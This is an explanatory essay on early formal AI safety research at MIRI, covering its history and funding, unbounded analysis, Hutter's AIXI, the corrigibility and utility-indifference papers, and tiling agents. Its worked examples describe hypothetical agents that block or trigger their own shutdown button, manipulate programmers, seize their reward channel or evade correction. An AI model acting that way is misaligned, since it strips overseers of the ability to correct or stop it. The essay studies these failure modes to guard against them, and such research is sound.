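# Formal mathematics in early AI safety research: what it was for and how it was misread

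## Who was doing mathematics for AI safety, and what did they publish?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, especially harm that might one day come from systems more capable than people. Between about 2013 and 2017, a small group of researchers studied the subject using pure mathematics. They defined idealised reasoners, many of which no computer could run, and proved theorems about how they would behave. Most of the group worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had six full-time researchers at the end of 2015.

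### The problem as it looked in 2013

The worry was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason and plan at least as well as people in all areas. Such a machine would pursue the goal its designers wrote down, which might differ from what they wanted. MIRI (2016) later gave the example of a system ordered to build a house for a homeless family. The system would need to avoid tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials even without a rule against it, because nobody can list every such exception in advance. In another example from the same announcement, a machine whose goal refers only to its sensor readings can succeed by making the sensors register a strawberry in an empty room. Faults like these are a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system can outplan its operators, the operators may get no chance to fix them.

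Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist who started the institute, used the name "Friendly AI" for an advanced AI whose goals are good for people. MIRI (2013) described it as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". A good deal of the mathematics was about stability, because if a machine can rewrite its own program, its good goals have to survive every rewrite.

Nobody in 2013 had a machine of this kind to test. Two years later, people were still asking how MIRI could do relevant work without feedback from real systems. Nate Soares, who had just become its executive director, agreed that "we don't have a practical AGI to poke at", and the institute gave this as its reason for starting with theory. Since so little was known about how advanced systems would work inside, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page for MIRI's research programme,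 proposed to develop basic concepts that engineers might need whatever the design.

### From advocacy to theorems

The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as its founders, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For its first four years the staff was Yudkowsky. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and that remained so until early 2013. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists what the institute had published on Friendly AI over those twelve years: a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by two other researchers. (Yudkowsky had done more than this in private, by the institute's account, but outsiders could not read it.)

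A week-long workshop in November 2012 changed the institute's plans. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google worked on logic and probability (MIRI, 2013). They produced a theorem about how far a system can describe the truth of its own statements, and the institute's leaders concluded that small gatherings of mathematicians were a cheap way to make progress. In December the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and agreed to change its own name so that the public would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and said that it also suited a move "toward more technical research".

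In April 2013, MIRI formally decided to do less outreach and turn to what it called Friendly AI math research. Some of the reasons were practical. MIRI argued that a mathematician with the right background can grasp a crisply stated problem quickly, and may enjoy working on it without sharing anyone's opinions about the future of AI, whereas readers of philosophy and forecasting must first accept a string of disputed assumptions. It had some evidence for this, since Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft of the workshop's theorem within hours of its appearing online. The choice of mathematics therefore partly reflected what academics would be willing to engage with, which matters to anyone inferring a theory of how to build AI from the form of the papers alone.

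MIRI's operation was tiny at first. In 2013 it ran five workshops for 35 researchers, of whom fifteen held doctorates and three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. It ended the year with five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, admitted in the 2013 review that the most common complaint from established researchers he approached was that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend.

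In December 2014 MIRI published its first technical research agenda, a main report and six supporting papers, which it introduced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The main report, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, sorted the open problems under three headings. "Highly reliable agent design" covers how an ideal agent should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and reason about agents as clever as itself. "Error tolerance" covers how to keep a flawed system correctable. "Value specification" covers how to convey to a machine what people want. The report was originally called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) explained that the institute changed the title in 2016 because the old one had not made plain that the programme was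 one approach among several. The programme has usually been called "agent foundations" since then.

Work under the three headings progressed at very different rates. MIRI rated its own 2015 progress as "sizable" on uncertainty about mathematics and only "limited" on error tolerance and value specification, and its 2016 ratings were much the same. These are self-assessments, but an organisation trying to flatter itself would probably not have given low ratings to two of its three headings. The ratings also fit the publications, since nearly all the celebrated results concern how an ideal agent reasons rather than what it should want.

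In May 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, on the narrower question of what would follow if AGI came from techniques much like the machine learning of the day, in which a system learns its behaviour from data. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, committed to spending most of their time on it for at least a year, while the other half stayed with agent foundations. MIRI began with a list of eight problems, including how a classifier can notice that its training examples leave a new case undecided, and how to stop a system from trying too hard to meet its goal. The full paper followed in July, with Yudkowsky as a fourth author, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) related it to a similar list of problems from researchers at Google Brain. Any reading of the institute's mathematics as a bet against machine learning has to account for this division of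 labour, although it came three years after the turn to research.

### People and money

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein made up the research team at the start of 2015. LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined that year. Soares moved into management in June, succeeding Muehlhauser. The team also had paid associates based elsewhere, including Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Vanessa Kosoy, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Ramana Kumar. By March 2017 the team had grown to seven, short of the ten it had planned for.

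The institute's budget was also modest. It took in $1,584,109 in 2015 and spent about $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed its finances and research in 2016. It raised $2,285,200 in 2016, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), against projected spending of $1.8 million to $2 million. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 of the 2016 total, despite strong reservations about the research.

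MIRI's researchers drew on theorists outside the institute. Marcus Hutter had mathematically defined an ideal reward-maximising agent, AIXI, which MIRI's researchers criticised but also used as an example of what a precise theory could look like. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later tried to formalise that argument. Christiano brought the central idea to the November 2012 workshop and was lead author of the resulting paper. He never joined MIRI's staff, and in 2016 he was one of the technical advisers who assessed its work for Open Philanthropy.

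### Definition, theorem, algorithm, program

Much of the later argument about these papers depends on the meanings of four words that people outside mathematics tend to confuse. Prime numbers are a convenient way to show the differences.

A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. A definition cannot be true or false, but it can be useful, and finding a useful one may take years. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from the definitions, such as the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. An algorithm is a finite list of steps. One algorithm tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number from 2 upwards. It always gives the right answer, but for a number of 300 digits no computer could finish it within the lifetime of the sun. A program is an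 algorithm written in code for a real machine, where memory is limited, users need the answer soon, and the code may contain mistakes.

Each step from definition to program takes extra work, and completing the early steps doesn't guarantee that anyone can complete the later ones. Readers can easily lose track of which steps are complete, as with *Logical Induction*, the best-known MIRI paper of 2016. In it, Garrabrant and his co-authors defined a criterion for assigning sensible odds to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and proved theorems about every reasoner that meets it. They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, which proves that it is achievable, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. MIRI distinguished the criterion from the algorithm in its annual review, but a reader who hears that the institute "has an algorithm" for mathematical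 reasoning will probably picture software.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, describes working code. HOL is a theorem prover, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented inside it a limited way for one reasoning system to trust another that reasons the same way. Their code works on logical formulas and is not an AI.

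The main papers, with the kind of result each one contains, are these:

| Year | Paper | Question | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano and others) | Can a system assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities? | Theorem |
| 2013 | *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky, Herreshoff) | Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does? | Theorems about an obstacle, with partial ways round it |
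| 2013 | *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (LaVictoire and others) | Can programs that read each other's code cooperate safely? | Definition of a class of agents, with theorems |
| 2014 | *Corrigibility* (Soares and others) | What would make an agent accept correction or shutdown? | Proposed definition, and proofs that candidate solutions fall short |
| 2015 | *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano) | How can agents reason about others as powerful as themselves? | Definition, with a theorem that such oracles exist |
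| 2015 | *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein, Kumar) | Can one proof system trust another like it? | Working program, with machine-checked proofs |
| 2016 | *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* (Critch) | Does safe cooperation survive when the programs have limited resources? | Theorem |
| 2016 | *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein) | Can agents learn to play well against others like themselves? | Theorem |
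| 2016 | *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau, Armstrong) | Can operators interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist? | Definition, with theorems about existing learning algorithms |
| 2016 | *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and others) | How should a reasoner set odds on mathematical claims it cannot yet settle? | Definition, theorems, and an algorithm too slow to use |

One entry in ten is a working program. MIRI also published other code without a paper, notably for the agents that read each other's source. Several of these works first appeared as technical reports or workshop papers. The grain of truth paper and *Safely Interruptible Agents* were published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a selective venue. MIRI rated its own record of publishing in prestigious venues as "moderate (but not great)".

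### Two readings

Someone new to this list who knows that its authors feared a catastrophe from AI could think they planned to work out the correct theory of reasoning, build a machine from it, and prove that the machine was safe. The institute's own words gave this reading some support. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a newsletter from the spring of 2013, Muehlhauser described the institute's new business as "the mathematical research required to build trustworthy" machine intelligence. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) also described turning philosophical problems into mathematical ones and then into engineering problems.

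The same list can also be read as the work of people who did not yet understand their problem and used definitions and theorems to find out where their ideas failed. MIRI (2016) supported this reading when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum jokingly asked about proving AIs friendly. Its serious answer was that "we don't generally think in terms of 'proving the friendliness' of an AI system", and that the hard part was working out what properties a safe system should have.

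## Why analyse a machine that could never be built?

The researchers deliberately studied reasoners that no computer could run. They first asked how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then how to solve it on a real computer. Yudkowsky described the method in an article called *unbounded analysis*, and his main argument for it comes from the history of chess.

### Chess before and after Shannon

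In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued, correctly, that it had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's proposed calculating engine could do arithmetic because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and gears can carry out a fixed sequence. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's free choices would upset any sequence built into the gears. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical demonstration.

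He had noticed a real difficulty, the huge number of possible continuations, but he lacked the idea that deals with it, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1950. A machine can consider every move the opponent might make, so it does not need to know which one the opponent will choose. From the current position, it lists every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends eventually, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make the game a draw. The machine then works backwards from these endings, marking each position with a result. If it is the machine's turn, the mark is the best result among the positions that can come next, and if it is the opponent's turn, the mark is the worst. When it has worked back to the current position, the machine plays the move with the best mark, which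 guarantees it at least that result against any opponent.

No computer could finish this search, so Shannon went on to describe methods that a real machine might use, such as looking a few moves ahead and judging the resulting positions by counting the pieces. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997, after programmers had come up with several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Deep Blue played very strong chess, but not the perfect chess that Shannon's full search would produce.

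Yudkowsky concluded that someone who has an unbounded solution may still be 47 years from a practical one, but that someone who has none is confused about what work the program must do. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so if nobody can describe a program that would succeed with unlimited computing power, nobody can describe a practical one either. Yudkowsky accepted that Poe might have found the idea of search by tinkering, perhaps by building gears to check whether a move is legal and then trying to add more. But he thought working on a whiteboard would be quicker, and he credited Shannon's easier time mostly to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's mathematical work on what computation is.

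On this view, AI safety was still in Poe's position, since nobody could write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer. MIRI therefore made a habit of imagining how to design a safe system with "a Jupiter-sized computer" and looking for obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome even in principle, as Soares (2016) described in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

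Yudkowsky had other reasons too. Anyone can work out the consequences of an exact proposal, whereas someone with a vague one can always claim that the critic misunderstood. Realistic detail can obscure an idea, and Poe would have learned much less from Deep Blue's code than from Shannon's outline. An ideal may also be a better guide to a very capable system than to a weak one, since early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to people to just play good moves. Finally, the AI programs of the time had no natural way to represent the situations that worried him, such as a machine reasoning about changes to its own code.

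Unlimited computing power is one idealisation, and an unrealistic setting is another. In a toy model, the agent may know its surroundings perfectly, take turns with them as in a board game, or be separated from them by a barrier that only sensor readings and commands can cross. Some toy models are small enough to work out by hand.

### AIXI, an exact definition of an impossible agent

Hutter's AIXI is to general intelligence roughly what Shannon's full search is to chess. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) first defined it, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gave a gentler account. Hutter began from an observation much like Yudkowsky's, that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has said exactly what the problem of driving is. He offered AIXI as a possible mathematical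 definition of the whole problem of AI.

In Hutter's set-up, an agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $y_k$, and the environment returns an input $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible without knowing in advance how the environment works. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

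$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\; V^{pq}_{k m_k}$$

The symbols are easiest to take from the right.

- $V^{pq}_{k m_k}$ is the total reward from the present cycle $k$ up to cycle $m_k$, the last one the agent plans for, if the agent follows policy $p$ in environment $q$.
- $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. The sum $\sum_q$ covers every program that would have produced exactly the inputs received so far, given the actions taken so far.
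- $\ell(q)$ is the length of that program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight it gets. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more, though no explanation that fits drops out entirely.
- $p$ is a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions. The inner maximum picks the best policy that agrees with the past actions and takes $y_k$ next.
- $\arg\max_{y_k}$ selects the action $y_k$ for which everything to its right comes out largest.

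Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight of the longer one. If action A would earn 1 point in the shorter program's world and nothing in the other, it scores 8. If action B would earn 5 points in the longer program's world and nothing in the other, it scores 5, so AIXI picks A. If B would earn 10 points instead, it scores 10, and AIXI picks B even though the longer program's world is less likely.

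AIXI is uncomputable. One reason that *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives is that infinitely many programs fit any history. Another is that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will produce its next output or run for ever, as Turing proved in 1936. Hutter therefore also defined a limited version that considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and gives each a time limit $t$. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of text, $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

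So AIXI was useless as a design, but because it was specified exactly, people could find out what was wrong with it. The formula refers only to a number that arrives through an input channel, not to what people want. Hutter expected humans to supply that number, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But an agent that predicts well enough would find that it can collect more reward by seizing the channel than by pleasing whoever operates it. Yudkowsky called AIXI a watershed for the field because Hutter had specified it completely, so its defenders could not answer this criticism with "Oh, I didn't mean that".

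Hutter himself found another limit. He imagined two possible worlds in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 1 brings full reward for ever and action 0 brings none, and in the other the results are reversed. Whichever action an agent chooses, it would get no reward in one of the two worlds. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks the information to tell which world it is in. Hutter still believed that AIXI was optimal in some suitable sense, but he could no longer claim that it would do nearly as well in every environment as an agent designed for that environment.

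AIXI also cannot represent damage to its own hardware. The formula assumes that the policy $p$ will choose every action up to cycle $m_k$, whatever happens outside. A candidate environment can include an anvil that falls on the agent, followed by blank observations and zero reward, but it cannot represent that the agent has stopped computing. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compared AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and treats AIXI both as a foil and as an example of how well researchers would like to understand agents that are part of their world.

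Other agents pose a further difficulty. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the first one's hypotheses, so the usual guarantees no longer apply.

These criticisms became common knowledge among safety researchers before anyone had proved all of them. The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter noted that people usually assumed this would fail, and that the assumption had motivated MIRI's replacement for AIXI, published in 2015. They proved that the repaired agent's predictions can go wrong even in a world where each input copies the last action, provided that an adversary picks the actions. Nobody yet knows whether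 the agent would ever choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a slightly adjusted version does learn any deterministic world. AIXI's exact definition made it possible to settle such questions by proof, but researchers relied on the untested assumption for ten years.

### The off switch, from wish to formula

Yudkowsky used the off switch to explain what he counted as progress. In an email that Soares excerpted in 2016, Yudkowsky described an early stage of thinking at which people joke that they want AIs to have an off switch, but that holding it might be dangerous. At the next stage, they realise that a particular mathematical problem about the switch is unsolved.

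The online reference work Arbital, which covered AI alignment, explains in its article *Utility indifference* why an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would resist being shut down, even with no fear of death. The agent expects to make fewer paperclips once it is off, so it gives higher scores to plans that keep it running. Its programmers could add a shutdown routine to the code, but if the agent can edit its code, the same calculation favours deleting the routine.

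Armstrong published the earliest technical proposal in 2010. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it did anything else. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested changing the AI's goal so that it would not care whether the explosives went off. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Armstrong kept the AI's original function $u$ for outcomes without an explosion, and for the others he used

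$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

where $U(E_1)$ is the average score, weighted by probability, of the outcomes in which the explosives go off, and $U(E_0)$ is the average score of the outcomes with the same history in which they do not. The subtraction cancels what the AI expected from being blown up. The addition replaces it with what the AI expected from carrying on. Armstrong wanted a random event such as a quantum measurement to trigger the explosives, because the formula can end up dividing zero by zero if the AI becomes certain of the result beforehand. He also warned that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement.

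*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2015) turned the wish for a correctable agent into a list of conditions. The paper calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button. It should not prevent a press, press the button itself or get anyone else to press it. Anything it builds, including new versions of itself, should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

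Analysing such a machine ruled out some easy ways to stop an agent deceiving its programmers or resisting correction. One was to penalise deception. But an agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" missed, and Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to let an agent run that search, even if it was expected to fail. Another was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. But an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, study the question, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

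Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and takes a final action $a_2$. The programmers have written two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The obvious plan is to use $U_N$ if the programmers leave the button alone and $U_S$ if they press it.

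A numerical example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from normal operation if it leaves the button alone, in which case there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 2 points, it can interfere and change that chance to either 10% or 90%.

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected score if shutdown earns 1 | Expected score if shutdown earns 20 | Expected score with compensation |
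|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 7.3 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Get someone to press it | 90% | 1.7 | 18.8 | 8 |

The agent blocks the shutdown button if shutdown scores too low, and gets the button pressed if shutdown scores too high, perhaps by doing something that alarms the programmers. In this tiny example, the programmers could make the agent indifferent by setting the shutdown score to exactly 10. But the right score changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that starts out indifferent will stop being indifferent if, say, it wins the lottery.

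The last column uses a variant of Armstrong's idea, which recalculates the balance for every first action:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $E$ is the average the agent expects, given the action $a_1$ and the condition after the bar. If the agent leaves the button alone and shutdown earns 1, then $f$ is $10 - 1 = 9$. A press is now worth $1 + 9 = 10$, the same as no press. If shutdown earns 20, $f$ is $-10$ and a press is again worth 10. Interfering with the button brings 8 either way, so the agent leaves it alone. Once somebody has pressed the button, the final action cannot change $f$, so the agent still does best by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved both points for their model in general. The agent will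 not accept any loss, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

### What still fails

The same theorem has a bad consequence. Suppose the agent is about to write software for construction machinery. A careful version would make the machines halt when someone presses the button. A careless version saves a little effort, so normal operation is worth 10.1 instead of 10, but after a press the machines would keep going and $U_S$ would be $-1000$. The compensation for the careless version is $10.1 + 1000 = 1010.1$, which brings the value of a press back to exactly 10.1. The agent writes the careless software because the compensation fully offsets the loss from a press, and 10.1 is more than 10.

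Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with finding this kind of flaw in Armstrong's original proposal, and traces it to the minus sign in front of a utility function: the worse the agent makes things under $U_S$, the bigger its bonus. By the same reasoning, an agent that can rewrite itself will not bother to keep its own shutdown routine. Soares and colleagues saw a conflict between two of their conditions. An agent that behaves exactly as normal until somebody presses the button will not spend anything on protecting the button. (A later version of Armstrong's scheme avoided this failure, they said, but led the agent to take bad gambles.)

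A coin toss illustrates another problem. The agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It can also build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula values each action by the score the agent expects if the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so building the arm scores 10. The agent therefore builds it, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads than before. It acts as though a commitment to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

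Even a perfect way of combining the two functions would leave $U_S$ undefined. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped all its machinery at once. If it took the building down first, parts of the agent might keep running for days. Soares and colleagues did not know which of these should count as shutting down.

Another proposal, described by Arbital, has the agent behave as if the chance of a button press were always 25%, so that it gains nothing by trying to change that chance. But if an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, such an agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then calculates that the chance of a strike has fallen to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the assumed chance of a press to match the true one. In the asteroid case, the simple version of that rule never settles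 on a probability. If the assumed chance is 10%, the agent plans to press if the asteroid hits, which makes the true chance 99%. If the assumed chance is 99%, it plans to press if the asteroid misses, which makes the true chance 1%, and the cycle repeats. They then proposed a version that treats the press as having no causes, but it was unclear what an agent reasoning that way would do.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong made more progress in 2016 with a narrower question. They studied whether learning systems that cannot rewrite themselves would learn to avoid interruptions. One common algorithm, Q-learning, rates each situation on the assumption that the best available action will follow, so interruptions do not affect its ratings. Another, SARSA, learns from the rewards it actually receives and can come to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a small change fixes this. Arbital attributes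 the success to a blind spot in these algorithms that a general intelligence would probably not share. Journalists reported the paper as though it had solved the off-switch problem in general, which neither author seems to have claimed.

A reader commenting on the Arbital article questioned the whole approach. The reader argued that corrigibility was supposed to come from something like intellectual humility, in an agent that takes seriously the possibility that its goals are wrong, and that balancing two scores treats a symptom of lacking that humility. Soares and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that a system would ideally understand that it may be flawed, that nobody was close to formalising such an understanding, and that the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs. They called the problem "wide-open" and said twice that they did not expect anyone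 to attach these buttons to real machines.

Five years' work therefore produced a precisely stated open problem. In the 2016 email, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress compared with the joke. He expected a solution in unbounded form next, and a version that works with real machine learning "much later". He was judging work by his own circle, so his assessment deserves some scepticism, but an outsider can check the example. The 2015 formula comes with a proof of what it achieves and a coin-toss example that shows where it fails, whereas the joke offers nothing to prove or refute.

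Others have also been able to build on it or argue against it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposed an AI that aims to be shut down, which the 2015 conditions forbid. Such an AI would press its own shutdown switch if it had access to it, so one that learned to escape control would shut down instead of harming people. *Corrigibility* raised the worry that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein called this a major challenge but argued that it is less serious than it looks.

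The mathematics is not deep. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the paper's results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, with no esoteric ideas about agents. Yudkowsky would not have minded. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved, and he expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple cores.

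### How the method goes wrong

A researcher who is free to make any assumption can assume away the hard part of a problem. In *unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that must decide whether to build a successor. The problem disappears if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the agent has to be bigger than the successor, and the question was how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. He thought the main warning sign was a paper that was too easy to write. The remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and require the next attempt to deal with it.

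A formal model can also leave the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. Yudkowsky imagined a philosopher of chess who says that the ideal program picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", gives goodness a Greek letter, and never says how to compute it. Someone could do the same with AIXI and the anvil by adding to the formula a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own hardware". The result would look complete, although nobody could program it. *Corrigibility* comes close to this with $U_S$, since the model assumes that the programmers have a correct description of shutting down. Soares and colleagues said in a footnote that the assumption was unrealistic and returned to it near the end, which is probably the best one can do without defining the term.

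Finally, nobody can run the code. A program that crashes or does something absurd shows its author the mistake at once, while a mistaken argument on paper can survive until a careful reader finds the error. Yudkowsky answered that people can learn to notice when they cannot write the next line, and that they can learn this at a whiteboard as well as at a keyboard. The chess philosopher would get stuck at the function for move goodness whether or not he had first programmed the board. This is a fair reply about undefined terms but a weaker one about errors of reasoning, and Yudkowsky accepted that some kinds of mistake were more likely to go uncaught. Work on self-trust in successors stayed on paper for about nine years before anyone tried a toy version in code. There was less excuse for keeping the off-switch model on paper, because its actions and observations form finite lists and an ordinary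 computer could have searched it for loopholes like the mechanical arm.

### What carries over to finite machines

Even if a researcher avoids all these traps, a theorem about a machine with infinite computing power might still be irrelevant to finite machines. Engineers do not usually make AI systems by simplifying AIXI. In 2016, reviewers raised a related complaint about theorems that describe only what a reasoner does in the limit of infinite time.

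Replying to one of them, Soares argued that practical systems will rely on rules of thumb, but that "if the heuristics are approximating something that wouldn't work", the approximation probably won't work very well either. Whether he is right depends on where a given argument uses infinite computing power. The coin-toss argument does not use it, since the agent compares only two options and anyone can do the sums by hand. A finite system that scores its options by the same formula and can think of the mechanical arm has the same reason to build it. A weaker system might be safe because it never thinks of the arm, and the argument tells us much less about a system with no explicit utility function.

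AIXI's trouble with worlds that contain another AIXI is different, because its infinite computing power causes the problem. AIXI is too powerful to appear in any world it can consider. A real machine has the opposite problem, because it is far smaller than the world. Finite agents may well have trouble modelling themselves and each other, but that needs a separate argument. MIRI's 2015 replacement, reflective AIXI, removes the mismatch by giving the agent and its possible environments access to the same hypothetical device. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement.

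Positive results about an idealised machine carry over least reliably to real ones. A proof that AIXI is optimal, in any sense, guarantees nothing about a program that approximates it, because the approximation may fail in the cases that matter.

The chess argument also doesn't show that researchers should look for a solution with unlimited computing first, even though people who cannot describe that solution cannot describe a practical one either. In 2003 Hutter gave driving as an example of a task that stays hard with infinite computing because nobody has defined it. Engineers have since put driverless cars on public roads by collecting data, testing the cars and correcting mistakes, without agreeing on a mathematical definition of good driving. A defender of unbounded analysis can answer that this worked because the engineers could always stop a car and change its software, and that the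 off-switch problem is about machines that might prevent this. Much of the case for beginning with impossible machines depends on that fear, so someone who expects to be able to correct advanced systems along the way has far less reason to begin there.

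## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An AI that can rewrite its own program needs a way to decide which new versions to trust, and each new version will face the same question when it designs its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), the paper that readers have most often taken for a blueprint. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

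Their main result was negative. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced an early draft, explained that the most straightforward way to write down such an agent runs into a difficulty of the kind Kurt Gödel found in arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work at the November 2012 workshop with Bárász and Christiano, who later became the best-known critic of this line of research.

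### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent in the model reasons in a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that can at least express ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

The agent cannot just check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor is worth building mainly for actions the agent would not have found itself. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* compares this to a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She cannot know what she will think of, or she would have thought of it already, but she expects the extra thoughts to be aimed at winning. MIRI's researchers named this kind of reasoning after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Their *New report* (2015) treated it as one part of keeping a rapidly self-improving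 system aligned with human interests.

The agent therefore needs a general argument. The obvious one is that the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be safe.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) gave the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Its engineers could require every update to come with a proof that it will not overwrite the file before the next replacement, and to pass a simple code comparison showing that the replacement mechanism has not changed. The engineers would then have to establish only once, from outside, that the mechanism accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions.

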